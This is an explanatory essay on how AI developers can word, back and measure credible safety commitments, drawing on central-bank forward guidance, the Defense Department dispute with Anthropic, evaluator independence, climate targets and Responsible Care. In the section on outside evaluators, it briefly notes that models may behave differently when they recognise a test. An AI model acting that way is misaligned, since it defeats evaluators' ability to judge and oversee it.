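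The best-known evidence that people rush to act before a restriction applies comes from American forests. Under the Endangered Species Act, a landowner whose trees shelter a protected species may lose the right to cut them. In a 2003 paper, Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael used data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina, where the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to cut the trees, and the younger the trees were when cut. Some owners apparently destroyed the habitat before the birds could arrive and trigger the restrictions.

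The law worked like an if-then commitment, since its restrictions applied only once the birds were present, and landowners could prevent that. A similar problem could arise if several developers agreed to restrict all models released after one of them reached a certain capability, because each would have a reason to release its next model sooner. Lueck and Michael observed landowners' choices without running an experiment, so plots near the birds may have differed in other ways. Their evidence is still much stronger than anything available for AI.

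There appears to be no documented case of users or deployers rushing to act before an AI developer's announced safety restriction took effect. In the nearest example, Chinese technology companies stockpiled hardware before the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips. But a government rather than a developer imposed those controls, and chips are easier to store than access to a model that runs on the developer's computers.

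### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest case of a large customer trying to override an AI developer's restrictions came in early 2026. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic kept its restrictions and challenged the label in court.

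Other customers had little reason to follow the department in leaving, even though it was large and highly visible. Most of them didn't want to use Claude for surveillance or weapons, so they would have gained nothing if the restrictions had been lifted. The model of one large player might seem to predict that they would leave too, but the large player's visibility matters most when the small players want the same thing.

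Unlike the currency trader, a government can also make it expensive for companies that want military contracts to stay with a supplier, by labelling that supplier a risk. In the global game, this lowers the cost of abandoning the commitment. If that cost fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and a commitment at 0.7, which had looked safe, would fall. This applies only to customers that the government can penalise, so a developer would have to estimate their share of its sales.

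OpenAI's agreement fits what the race model predicts of a rival, since the department could replace at least part of what it had lost. But OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, so this is not simply a case of a rival offering unrestricted access. How much the agreement undercut Anthropic depends on how the two companies' terms work in practice, which outsiders can't easily observe.

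Anthropic was defending restrictions that already applied, which differs from keeping a promise about the future in at least three ways. Customers can see whether the developer enforces an existing restriction. They have also arranged their work around it, so they would notice its removal and someone would have to explain it. And the developer is already living with the drawbacks. A future restriction has none of these protections. A large customer can ask for an exemption before the rule has inconvenienced anyone, and the developer can grant it, or postpone the whole rule, without removing a safeguard that anyone already has.

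On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, in the same week that it refused the department's demands. It gave up a distant, open-ended promise that might have done it great harm, and kept two specific restrictions even though doing so harmed it immediately. This comparison proves little, because it covers one company in one week and the two decisions differed in many ways besides timing. A deployer could reasonably raise its estimate of the probability that Anthropic will defend its existing restrictions against a powerful customer. It would have much less reason to raise p for a restriction that Anthropic has only announced.

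## Writing an announcement that changes behaviour

The developer in the running example could announce its plan like this: "Over the coming year, we intend to introduce stronger safeguards for high-risk cybersecurity uses of our most capable models, working with customers and outside experts." A deployer that reads this would probably wait, because it can't tell what it will have to build, when it will need it, or how anyone would know if the developer changed its mind.

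### Promising an action or a result

The developer could promise an action ("we will restrict access to verified customers") or a result ("we will keep the risk of serious misuse below this level"). *Managing Expectations* (Angeletos and Sastry, 2021) compares the two for a central bank, which can promise to keep interest rates at zero until a certain date or to do whatever it takes to bring unemployment down to a certain level.

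Their model has two main equations, adapted here to deployers. Let τ be how strictly the developer restricts access, K how much deployers prepare on average, and Y the level of safety that results:

Y = (1 − c)τ + cK

where c is the share of safety that depends on deployers' own work. Each deployer chooses its preparation as

kᵢ = (1 − g)Eᵢ[τ] + gEᵢ[Y]

where g measures how far its choice depends on the overall result, as opposed to the restriction itself.

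If all deployers reason perfectly and this is common knowledge, it makes no difference whether the developer promises an action or a result, because deployers can work out one from the other. Angeletos and Sastry then suppose that every deployer hears the promise but believes that only a fraction λ of the others did. After an action promise, a deployer has to guess the result. It underestimates what others will do, so it expects less safety than there will be and prepares too little. After a result promise, it has to guess how strict the developer's restriction will be. Because it expects little from the others, it expects the developer to compensate with a stricter restriction, and it prepares too much.

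Suppose c is 0.4, λ is 0.75, and the developer makes a promise that would lead deployers to prepare at a level of 100 under common knowledge. They actually prepare as follows:

| | After an action promise | After a result promise |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers care mostly about the restriction (g = 0.2) | 98 | 110 |
| Deployers care mostly about the result (g = 0.8) | 89 | 103 |

Angeletos and Sastry proved that the action promise works better than the result promise only when g is below some cutoff. In the running example g is probably low, since an unready deployer loses $500,000 when the restriction starts, whatever happens to overall misuse. The developer should therefore promise the restriction. An insurer that covers many companies against hacking would care more about the result.

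The developer shouldn't promise both an exact level of strictness for the rule and an exact level of safety. Once deployers have decided how much to prepare, the strictness of the rule determines the level of safety, so if they prepare less than the developer expected, the developer has to break one of the promises.

The theorem assumes that deployers consistently misjudge each other. If they are merely unsure what others have heard and are right on average, the form of the promise again makes no difference to what the developer can achieve. The theorem also assumes that the developer always keeps its word. *Instrument-Based versus Target-Based Rules* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies a central bank that can't commit itself, and there a result is harder to judge than an action because it depends on outside shocks as well as on policy. Results are even harder to judge for AI risk, because a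 year without serious misuse might reflect good safeguards or luck, and nobody publishes a misuse rate the way governments publish unemployment rates. By contrast, anyone can test whether an unverified account gets through.

### Choosing a date or a condition

The phrase "over the coming year" is close to what economists call open-ended guidance, which contains no precise date or figure. *The Federal Reserve's Response to the Global Financial Crisis* (2023) distinguishes it from calendar-based guidance, which covers a stated period, and state-contingent guidance, which depends on economic conditions. Deployers can budget more easily if the announcement gives a date, but tying the safety measure to a condition can make it take effect when the danger appears.

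Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, detailed one condition in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The condition, which he calls a tripwire, is for models that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model meets the condition if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably keeps a determined person from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. Until the developer can do both, it must not release the model or even keep it.

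Nobody can directly test whether a model meets this condition, because the participants would have to make and release a weapon, so Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Researchers can ask volunteers to attempt the hardest steps with a harmless organism. They can also let novices message a human expert, see where the expert helps most, and check whether a model answers the same questions as well as the expert. Most often they test the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry. A poor score suggests the model is far from the tripwire, but a good score doesn't show that the model has reached it, as Anthropic later found with its own quick tests.

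Since the tests are rough, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so the measure falls due when a model seems close to the tripwire. A buffer also gives deployers time to prepare. Suppose a developer's models become dangerous at a score of 60 on a hacking test, scores rise by 5 points a month, and deployers need three months to build verification. The measure then has to fall due at a score of 45 or lower. If the developer sets the threshold at 40, deployers have a month to spare. But if scores start rising by 10 points a month, the models go from 40 to 60 in two months, a month before deployers are ready.

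Karnofsky argues that conditional commitments have a political advantage: people who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who expect it in decades can support the same text, since the second group thinks it will require little beyond testing. This is less helpful to a deployer that is waiting for others to build what it needs, because those others may all support the text and still start preparing years apart.

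Karnofsky also suggested an escape clause that applies if a company without such a commitment is close to building more capable models. A developer that includes one should at least promise to give notice before using it. He didn't expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run, and thought regulation would have to back those commitments.

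### What happened when two thresholds arrived early

On 12 December 2012, the Federal Reserve (2012) announced that it expected to keep its main interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, projected inflation was no higher than 2.5%, and long-term inflation expectations remained stable. Unemployment was then 7.8%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve again reduces bond purchases, keeps key rate near zero* (2014).

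The Bank of England followed in August 2013 with *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance*, in which its policy committee said it didn't intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Three "knockouts" could end this guidance sooner: high forecast inflation, unstable inflation expectations, or a threat to the financial system that regulators couldn't otherwise contain. The committee thought that tying its guidance to a condition rather than a date would show people more clearly how it would respond to events.

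The Bank of England also stressed that 7% unemployment was a threshold, not a trigger, meaning that the committee would reconsider interest rates at that point but not necessarily raise them. The American threshold worked the same way, but the economist Alan Blinder, quoted by Angeletos and Sastry, recalled that much of the public heard only that rates would rise as soon as unemployment fell below 6.5%. John Williams, then president of the San Francisco Fed, had told his colleagues beforehand that the unemployment rate would take "center stage".

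Unemployment reached both thresholds earlier than expected. In August, the Bank of England had forecast that unemployment would stay above 7% until the summer of 2016, according to City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*, but it fell below 7% in February 2014. ThinkAdvisor's *Fed changes interest rate policy linking to wider data range* (2014) reports that American unemployment was down to 6.7% that month, having fallen faster than officials had predicted.

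The Bank of England (2014) treated its guidance as having expired, replaced it and left the interest rate unchanged. Employment had grown quickly while productivity had barely improved, and the committee judged that the economy still had room to grow. So unemployment had reached the threshold, but the economy was not in the condition the threshold was meant to identify.

The Federal Reserve changed its wording before unemployment reached 6.5%. In December 2013 it added that its interest rate would probably stay near zero "well past the time" when that happened. In March 2014 it dropped the figure and promised to consider a wide range of information. Janet Yellen (2014), who chaired the Federal Reserve, said at her press conference that conditions had changed but the committee's intentions had not. Narayana Kocherlakota, a committee member, voted against the statement and believed that part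 of the new wording weakened the credibility of the committee's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2% and made policy more uncertain (Federal Reserve, 2014).

Forecasters surveyed by Reuters evidently understood that reaching the British threshold of 7% unemployment wouldn't automatically lead to a rise in interest rates. By January 2014, they expected unemployment to reach 7% sooner than before but hadn't changed their forecast of the first rate rise, according to that month's Bank of England (2014) minutes. In financial markets, however, the expected date of a rate rise had moved a few months earlier, although stronger economic news could also explain this. Market interest rates had also risen after the original announcement, and one of several reasons the Bank of England (2013) considered was that the threshold or the knockouts were stricter than investors had expected.

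Angeletos and Sastry report that after December 2012, professional forecasters disagreed less about US economic growth and more about US interest rates. Their theory predicts this when a central bank switches from promising an action to promising a result, but they accept that one episode can't test the theory.

Neither central bank broke its literal promise. Reaching a threshold early would be harder for an AI developer to manage, because it would have to introduce a costly safeguard before it was ready, whereas the banks only had to reconsider a policy. The developer's indicator could also stop working, for example if a model scored well on a hacking test because it had seen similar tasks in training. These are inferences, but they suggest that the developer should decide in advance whether reaching the threshold starts the safeguard or only a review. Deployers can plan around an automatic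 start, while a review lets the developer correct a bad indicator. The developer could combine the two by starting the safeguard automatically and lifting it only after a published review.

### Adding nearer milestones

Doubt about what others know weakens the response to distant promises most, so the developer has a reason to bring part of the work forward. Suppose each deployer fully believes that a restriction in eight quarters will require it to spend an extra $100,000. With γ, α and λ at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.75, as before, each spends about $18,900 today. If half of the requirement is due in two quarters and the other half in eight, each spends about $45,400 today. Under common knowledge, the same change would raise spending only from about $43,000 to $62,000.

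Milestones that are hard to meet also give deployers an early test of whether the developer will keep its commitment. If the developer misses one, deployers find out before they have spent all they planned to. Publishing a progress update would be too easy to be a useful test.

Starting the rule early can leave deployers too little time to build for it, but delaying it gives users longer to rush through unverified work. The developer could reduce both problems by applying the rule to new customers first, since they have no existing systems to rebuild and would have no reason to sign up just to use the model before the deadline.

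### Letting deployers see who else has heard

Michael Chwe, a game theorist, argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help people act together because everyone present can see that everyone else is present. One of his examples is the advertisement that launched Apple's Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. The Macintosh was incompatible with other computers, so it was worth more to each buyer if many others bought it. Each viewer knew that millions of others were watching. Chwe also found that companies selling such goods tended to advertise on popular television programmes and pay more per viewer.

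The developer could announce its restriction on high-risk work at a meeting of its main deployers and take questions about which work counts as high-risk. Separate e-mails might inform just as many people, but wouldn't show them who else had been told. If some deployers also announced at the meeting that they had ordered verification systems, the others would have evidence that those deployers believed the promise.

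Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin warned in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) that publicity can do harm. In their model, recast here, each deployer wants its preparation to fit what the developer will really do, but also wants to match the other deployers. If r is the weight it puts on matching, θ what the developer will do and ā the average preparation, its best choice is

aᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ[θ] + rEᵢ[ā]

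The deployer has seen a public announcement and also has private information, perhaps from talking to the developer's staff. Everyone has seen the announcement, so it is the better guide to what others will do, and deployers rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. If A is the precision of the announcement and B that of the private information (the inverse of the variance of their errors), the announcement's share of the weight is

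A / (A + (1 − r)B)

When r is 0.75 and the announcement is as precise as deployers' private information, deployers give the announcement 80% of the weight, although 50% would give the best estimate of θ. If the announcement is only a tenth as precise as their private information, they give it 29%, although 9% would give the best estimate. Their average squared error is then about a third larger than if the developer had announced nothing.

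Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this happens only under unlikely conditions. In the model, making a public statement more precise can do harm only if people put more than half the weight on matching each other and the statement is less than an eighth as precise as their private information. When the two are equally precise, people always do better with the statement than without it. In the example above, the statement reduces their average squared error by about a third.

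A developer knows its own plans much better than its customers do, so Svensson's reply probably holds for a specific promise. The original warning is more relevant to a vague promise such as "stronger safeguards", because a security company may learn more from one conversation with its account manager. Morris and Shin also assume that society gains nothing when people match each other's actions. But in the running example, deployers that build together pay less for identity checks, which is another reason to announce a clear promise publicly.

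### Making a breach costly and visible

The developer saves $2 million by dropping its restriction, so deployers will want to know what it would lose by doing so and whether anyone would notice. The entries in this table are inferences from the example.

| Kind of proof | What a breach costs the developer | Who can see a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit held by a trustee | The whole deposit | The trustee, if someone is checking | The developer also loses it by dropping a rule that turns out to be useless |
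| Contracts with customers | Refunds or damages | Deployers can see a missed start date but not a secret exemption | Little is at stake if few deployers sign |
| Outside evaluators | Bad publicity | The evaluators, and the public if they may publish | The developer controls their access |
| Legal duty | A fine or a court order | Officials, if they can inspect | Fines can be too small, as under SB 53, and cases are slow |

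If each contract entitled a deployer to $60,000 after a breach, at least 34 deployers would have to sign before the developer owed more than $2 million. When deployers most distrusted the promise, few would have signed, so contracts would protect them least. A deposit avoids this problem because its size doesn't depend on how many deployers prepare.

Outside evaluators can find what customers can't see, but only if they have enough time. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had agreed with OpenAI on five working days to test the Astra model before its release but got only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests they often need at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would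 change this.

Evaluators also have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard from some who are careful about what they say because they want to be let back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Refusing fees doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR accepts free computing and access to unreleased models from AI companies but no other payment, and it has disclosed that these give it an incentive to keep relations cordial.

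Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the present system of AI evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, which Anthropic has also endorsed. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and for companies to give several groups the same access their own safety staff have.

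Laws could secure that access, though people disagree about how well they would work. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing that is only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology replies that companies assessed only because a law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes deeper changes harder. In September Governor Newsom signed laws setting standards for verification organisations and creating a registry of evaluators. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026) reports that he also asked for recommendations on external evaluation, due by 16 November, but that neither candidate to succeed him had committed to requiring it.

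Even with enough time and full independence, evaluators can't always measure what a developer has promised. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results hold outside the settings researchers tried. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an evaluators' industry group, still considers evaluations among the best evidence available. These limits matter much more for a promise to keep risk below some level than for a promise to restrict access, because an evaluator can check whether an unverified customer could use a model without predicting how the model will behave in the world.

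### The promise rewritten

Suppose the developer makes its announcement on 1 January 2027 and wants the restriction to start in four quarters. It could replace the vague sentence with these clauses:

| New wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|
| "From 1 January 2028, our models will exploit weaknesses in live networks only for customers whose identity we have verified and whose use we log." | An action replaces "stronger safeguards" and a date replaces "over the coming year", so deployers know what to build and by when. |
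| "This includes tests that the network's owner has authorised. It does not include scans that only list weaknesses." | Deployers no longer have to guess how others interpret "high-risk". |
| "We will publish our verification standard by 1 April 2027 and apply the rule to new customers from 1 July." | Deployers can start work early. The July milestone also loses the developer some sales, so keeping it is good evidence. |
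| "If our evaluator finds that one of our models scores above 40 on its hacking test, the rule will start within three months. Until the rule starts, we will not release any model that scores above 60." | The date no longer leaves a gap if the danger arrives early, and the second sentence covers the case where scores rise faster than expected. |
| "We may postpone the January start once, by up to three months, if we give three months' notice. We will exempt no customer." | Deployers know how far the plan can change, and a large customer has less to bargain for. |
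| "Each quarter the evaluator will try to get past our checks, inspect the list of accounts with access, and publish its findings." | "Outside experts" now have a specific job that they can do reliably, and the public can see the results. |
| "A trustee will hold $3 million, which we will lose if the evaluator finds that we have broken this promise before 2029." | Breaking the promise now costs more than the $2 million it would save, if the evaluator is likely to find out. |

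The developer should name the evaluator and the test, and pay the evaluator's full fee in advance so that it can't withhold payment to punish an unwelcome finding. If the developer loses the deposit, the trustee could compensate deployers for what they spent on verification, up to $200,000 each, and give any remainder to charity. Without the $200,000 limit, a few well-prepared deployers might gain more from a breach than from the restriction.

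The deposit deters a breach if the developer thinks it has more than a two-thirds chance of losing the money. Suppose the deposit raises q, the probability that an opportunist keeps the promise, from 0.2 to 0.9. With s at 0.8 and μ at 0.5, p rises from 0.48 to 0.76. p also depends much less on the developer's character. As μ varies from 0.3 to 0.7, p now ranges from 0.74 to 0.78, instead of from 0.35 to 0.61. These new values are well above the 0.4 that the deployer needs, but below the 0.86 that a slow regulator would need to justify waiting.

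## Checking whether behaviour has changed

The rewritten promise gives deployers a year's notice, so researchers can watch them prepare during 2027. Researchers need to start asking about spending plans before the announcement, because a deployer asked in 2028 about its 2026 spending plans may not remember them or may give a flattering answer.

### Measuring the change

Suppose deployers that do high-risk security work spent an average of $10,000 a quarter on verification and logging in mid-2026, and $40,000 in the first quarter of 2027. The announcement didn't necessarily cause the whole $30,000 increase, since spending on security may have been rising anyway. Researchers need a comparison group, such as deployers that use the same developer's models but never work on live networks. If that group's spending rose from $8,000 to $20,000, the estimated effect of the announcement is $30,000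 minus $12,000, or $18,000. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that spending in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the announcement, which is more plausible if it had changed by similar amounts over several earlier quarters.

The announcement may also affect the comparison group. If it makes identity checks cheaper for everyone, and this accounts for $5,000 of the comparison group's increase, the true effect on the security deployers is $23,000. Customers of a rival developer are a worse comparison group, because some may have switched to that developer to avoid the rule.

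Deployers can also react before the official date. Suppose account managers told their largest customers about the plan in October 2026, and average spending rose to $25,000 that quarter. A researcher who used that quarter as the baseline would measure an increase of $15,000 instead of $30,000. The baseline has to come from before the first leak, rumour or private briefing, and the developer can help by publishing the date it first told any customer.

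What to count depends on the group:

| Group | Actions to record | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Dates of sign-ups, cancellations and identity checks; how often people check the model's work; amount of restricted work each month | A rise in restricted work may be a rush that reverses later |
| Deployers | Signed orders for verification and logging; staff hired; their own filters cancelled | An auditor or another law may have required the order |
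| Regulators | Bills introduced, amended or withdrawn; inspections; staff assigned | A bill may fail because of lobbying or an election |

Researchers should also record what people say, because a deployer that calls the promise credible but hasn't ordered anything may be waiting for others to act. There are too few regulators for averages to mean much, so the best evidence about them comes from documents, such as a memo in which officials explain why they dropped a clause from a draft.

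### Estimating λ from a survey

Researchers can estimate λ, the degree of common knowledge, by asking deployers before and after the announcement how likely the restriction is to start on time, and what probability they think other deployers assign to this on average. Suppose the average answer to the first question rises from 20% to 60%, and to the second from 20% to 46%. Deployers' own beliefs have risen by 40 points and their estimates of others' beliefs by 26, so λ is about 26/40, or 0.65.

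With γ at 0.5, α at 0.4 and four quarters to go, the earlier formula gives today's response as a share of its common-knowledge value:

((γ + αλ) / (γ + α))ᵀ⁻¹ = (0.76 / 0.9)³ ≈ 0.60

A 40-point rise in belief would lead each deployer to spend about $26,200 more this quarter under common knowledge, so the prediction is about $15,800. If the survey covered 200 deployers and their individual changes had a standard deviation of 30 points, sampling error alone would give a range of about 0.53 to 0.77 for λ and $13,000 to $19,000 for the prediction. The measured $18,000 is within that range, but discounting of distant events could also explain it.

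The estimate depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Each further layer of belief moves 0.65 times as much as the one before | The third and fourth layers might hardly move, or move almost as much as the second | Anywhere from 44% to 71% |
| γ is 0.5 and α is 0.4 | Deployers might depend on each other less (α = 0.2) or more (α = 0.8), with the same sum | 78% or 33% |
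| Nobody learns more before the restriction starts | Suppliers and reminders spread the news | Higher |
| Only the announcement changed beliefs | A trade magazine reports that most deployers are ignoring the rule | Higher or lower |
| Deployers have similar long-run views of the developer | Some have distrusted it for years and know that others don't | Higher or lower |

The first row gives a range because Angeletos and Lian didn't prove that higher layers of belief weaken at a constant rate. In their theory, the ratio between layers is also a regression coefficient, which describes how the layers move together on average. One announcement gives only one observation of that relationship, so researchers should repeat the survey for other announcements, with new deployers each time because the questions may draw attention to the promise.

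Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues (2021) ran a survey of this kind in *Do You Know That I Know That You Know...?*, asking managers in New Zealand what they expected of the economy and what they thought other managers expected. They gave the managers different kinds of information and measured how both sets of beliefs changed. A follow-up survey showed how long the changes lasted and whether they affected business decisions. Developers could copy this design by sending randomly chosen deployers a summary of what other deployers believe, then comparing their orders for verification systems with those of deployers who did not receive it.

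The results are a reason not to rely too heavily on a single λ. The basic model, in which people differ only because they receive different imperfect signals, didn't fully fit the answers. *Do You Know that I Know that You Know…?*, the published version, reports that allowing managers to hold different long-run views fixed this, but assuming that they reason for only a few rounds did not.

### What the companies would have done anyway

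The effects of the White House commitments were hard to assess because nobody had planned in advance how to measure them. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models was one of the outside experts who reviewed the companies' replies for MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024). He said it wasn't clear what the commitments had changed, or whether the companies would have taken the same measures anyway.

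The experts had no good way to find out whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories included most of the leading developers, so there were few similar companies to compare them with. President Biden's executive order expanded on the commitments within months and could have caused some of the same changes. Companies also have commercial reasons to test their products. The later compliance scores don't establish whether the commitments caused any changes either.

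Bommasani also wanted to know whether the measures worked. Meta, Amazon and Anthropic said they had worked with Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, but he would have liked specifics on how this reduced the risks to children. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

Budgets and project plans dated before July 2023 would have helped, and an auditor could have read them in confidence. Another option was to compare practices within each company. If spending on the kinds of testing named in the commitments had grown faster than spending on other kinds, that would have been some evidence of an effect, although a company might have moved money to them from other testing.

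### Climate targets that disappeared

Many corporate climate targets have already fallen due. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, using the reports that companies submit to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental disclosures. It found that 633 companies (60.8%) met their targets, 88 (8.5%) failed, and 320 (30.7%) stopped reporting on the target without disclosing the outcome. For example, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), Finnair's financial statements didn't mention its 2020 target when that year arrived, but the airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

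Among companies that reported an outcome, 88% kept their promise. Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for some of the companies that went silent, and 63% of those would have missed their targets. If the same was true of all 320 silent companies, the overall success rate was about 72%. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of them. For AI, researchers should list every promise on the day a developer makes it and treat disappearance as a separate outcome.

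Hardly anyone noticed the failures. The media covered three of the 88, and all three companies had admitted failure in their own sustainability reports. The researchers found 78 such reports from companies that had failed, and only 26 acknowledged the failure. The twelve companies that issued press releases about their results had all succeeded.

Jiang and colleagues then checked whether companies were penalised for missing their targets. They examined share prices and trading over three days around the release of the results, and used difference-in-differences to compare companies that missed with those that succeeded on media sentiment, environmental ratings and shareholder proposals. They found no significant penalty overall, although one agency gave lower ratings to companies that had missed unambitious targets. The two groups had not been diverging before 2020, and markets, media and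 rating agencies had not already reacted to progress reports from 2018 and 2019. But when companies first announced their targets, their environmental ratings and long-term media sentiment had improved, while their share prices hadn't moved significantly.

This doesn't prove that failure had no consequences. Only 88 companies failed, and the comparison ended in 2021, soon after most of the results came out. When headlines reported that Kraft Heinz and FedEx had missed their targets, their shares fell by 5.8% and 4.2% more than market movements would predict, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that investors may have been unaware of the other failures rather than indifferent to them, and that companies suffer more for admitting failure than for hiding it.

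Disclosure laws didn't obviously help. In countries that required environmental disclosure, 34% of companies let their targets disappear, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, or that reports of success are less reliable where the law is weaker. A law requiring AI developers to publish their commitments could have a similar result unless it also required them to report how each one ended.

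The lack of penalties hasn't discouraged new promises. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and that many of these targets are at risk.

The comparison with AI is closest for broad promises such as supporting safety research, since few customers would notice if a company stopped mentioning them. A deployer that has spent $200,000 on a verification system would notice if the restriction didn't start. Promises that require customers to prepare are therefore probably harder to drop quietly, though nobody has tested this.

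### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers better evidence on whether voluntary programmes change conduct. In October 1989, after several well-publicised accidents, including one in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands, the main American trade association required its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how much members had to cut pollution. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for failing to comply.

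In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the government. Their sample contained 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

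After 1990, the programme's members improved no faster than they had before, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. A report on members alone could have made the programme look like a success, because the industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector had also been more likely to join.

In some of the tests, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, but that test could estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that membership didn't help than that it did harm. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to non-members and pushed them to improve.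 If so, comparing members with non-members would hide a benefit to the industry, just as cheaper identity checks would hide part of the effect on deployers.

For AI, the main obstacle to such a study is a lack of data. American factories had been reporting their releases since 1987, before the programme began, whether or not they later joined. There is no comparable public record of AI misuse or deployers' safeguards. Outsiders probably won't be able to use California's anonymised incident reports to compare companies that made a commitment with those that didn't. A regulator could solve this by collecting the same figures from both groups and giving researchers confidential access.

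Measurement can also improve a programme. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need impartial compliance checks, and that members must be disciplined by pressure from outside groups or the threat of a law.

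### Signs that a reported effect is false

Press coverage shows how many people might have heard a promise, which can help explain λ, but it isn't a response because it doesn't show that anyone acted on the news. In the emissions study, the media covered the original climate targets of 89 companies but the outcomes of only 51.

Researchers should also doubt that the announcement caused a change if the change began before anyone could have heard about the plan, or if it was just as large in areas that the promise didn't cover. If deployers increased their spending on data backups as much as on identity checks, a general concern about security is a more likely cause than the announcement. Researchers should be similarly doubtful of a claim based on one favourable measure out of many. If an announcement has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% level, there is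 a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant. Naming the main measure before the announcement prevents researchers from choosing it afterwards.

Stopping measurement before the due date can make a promise look better or worse than it is. Deployers may cancel their orders if the developer postpones the restriction. Suppose the security company in the earlier example brings its next 25 network tests forward. A researcher who stops in December 2027 would see demand double, while one who continues until the end of March would see the usual 50 tests over six months, all of them unverified. Measurement should therefore continue for at least two quarters after the restriction actually starts, and the count should restart if the developer postpones it.
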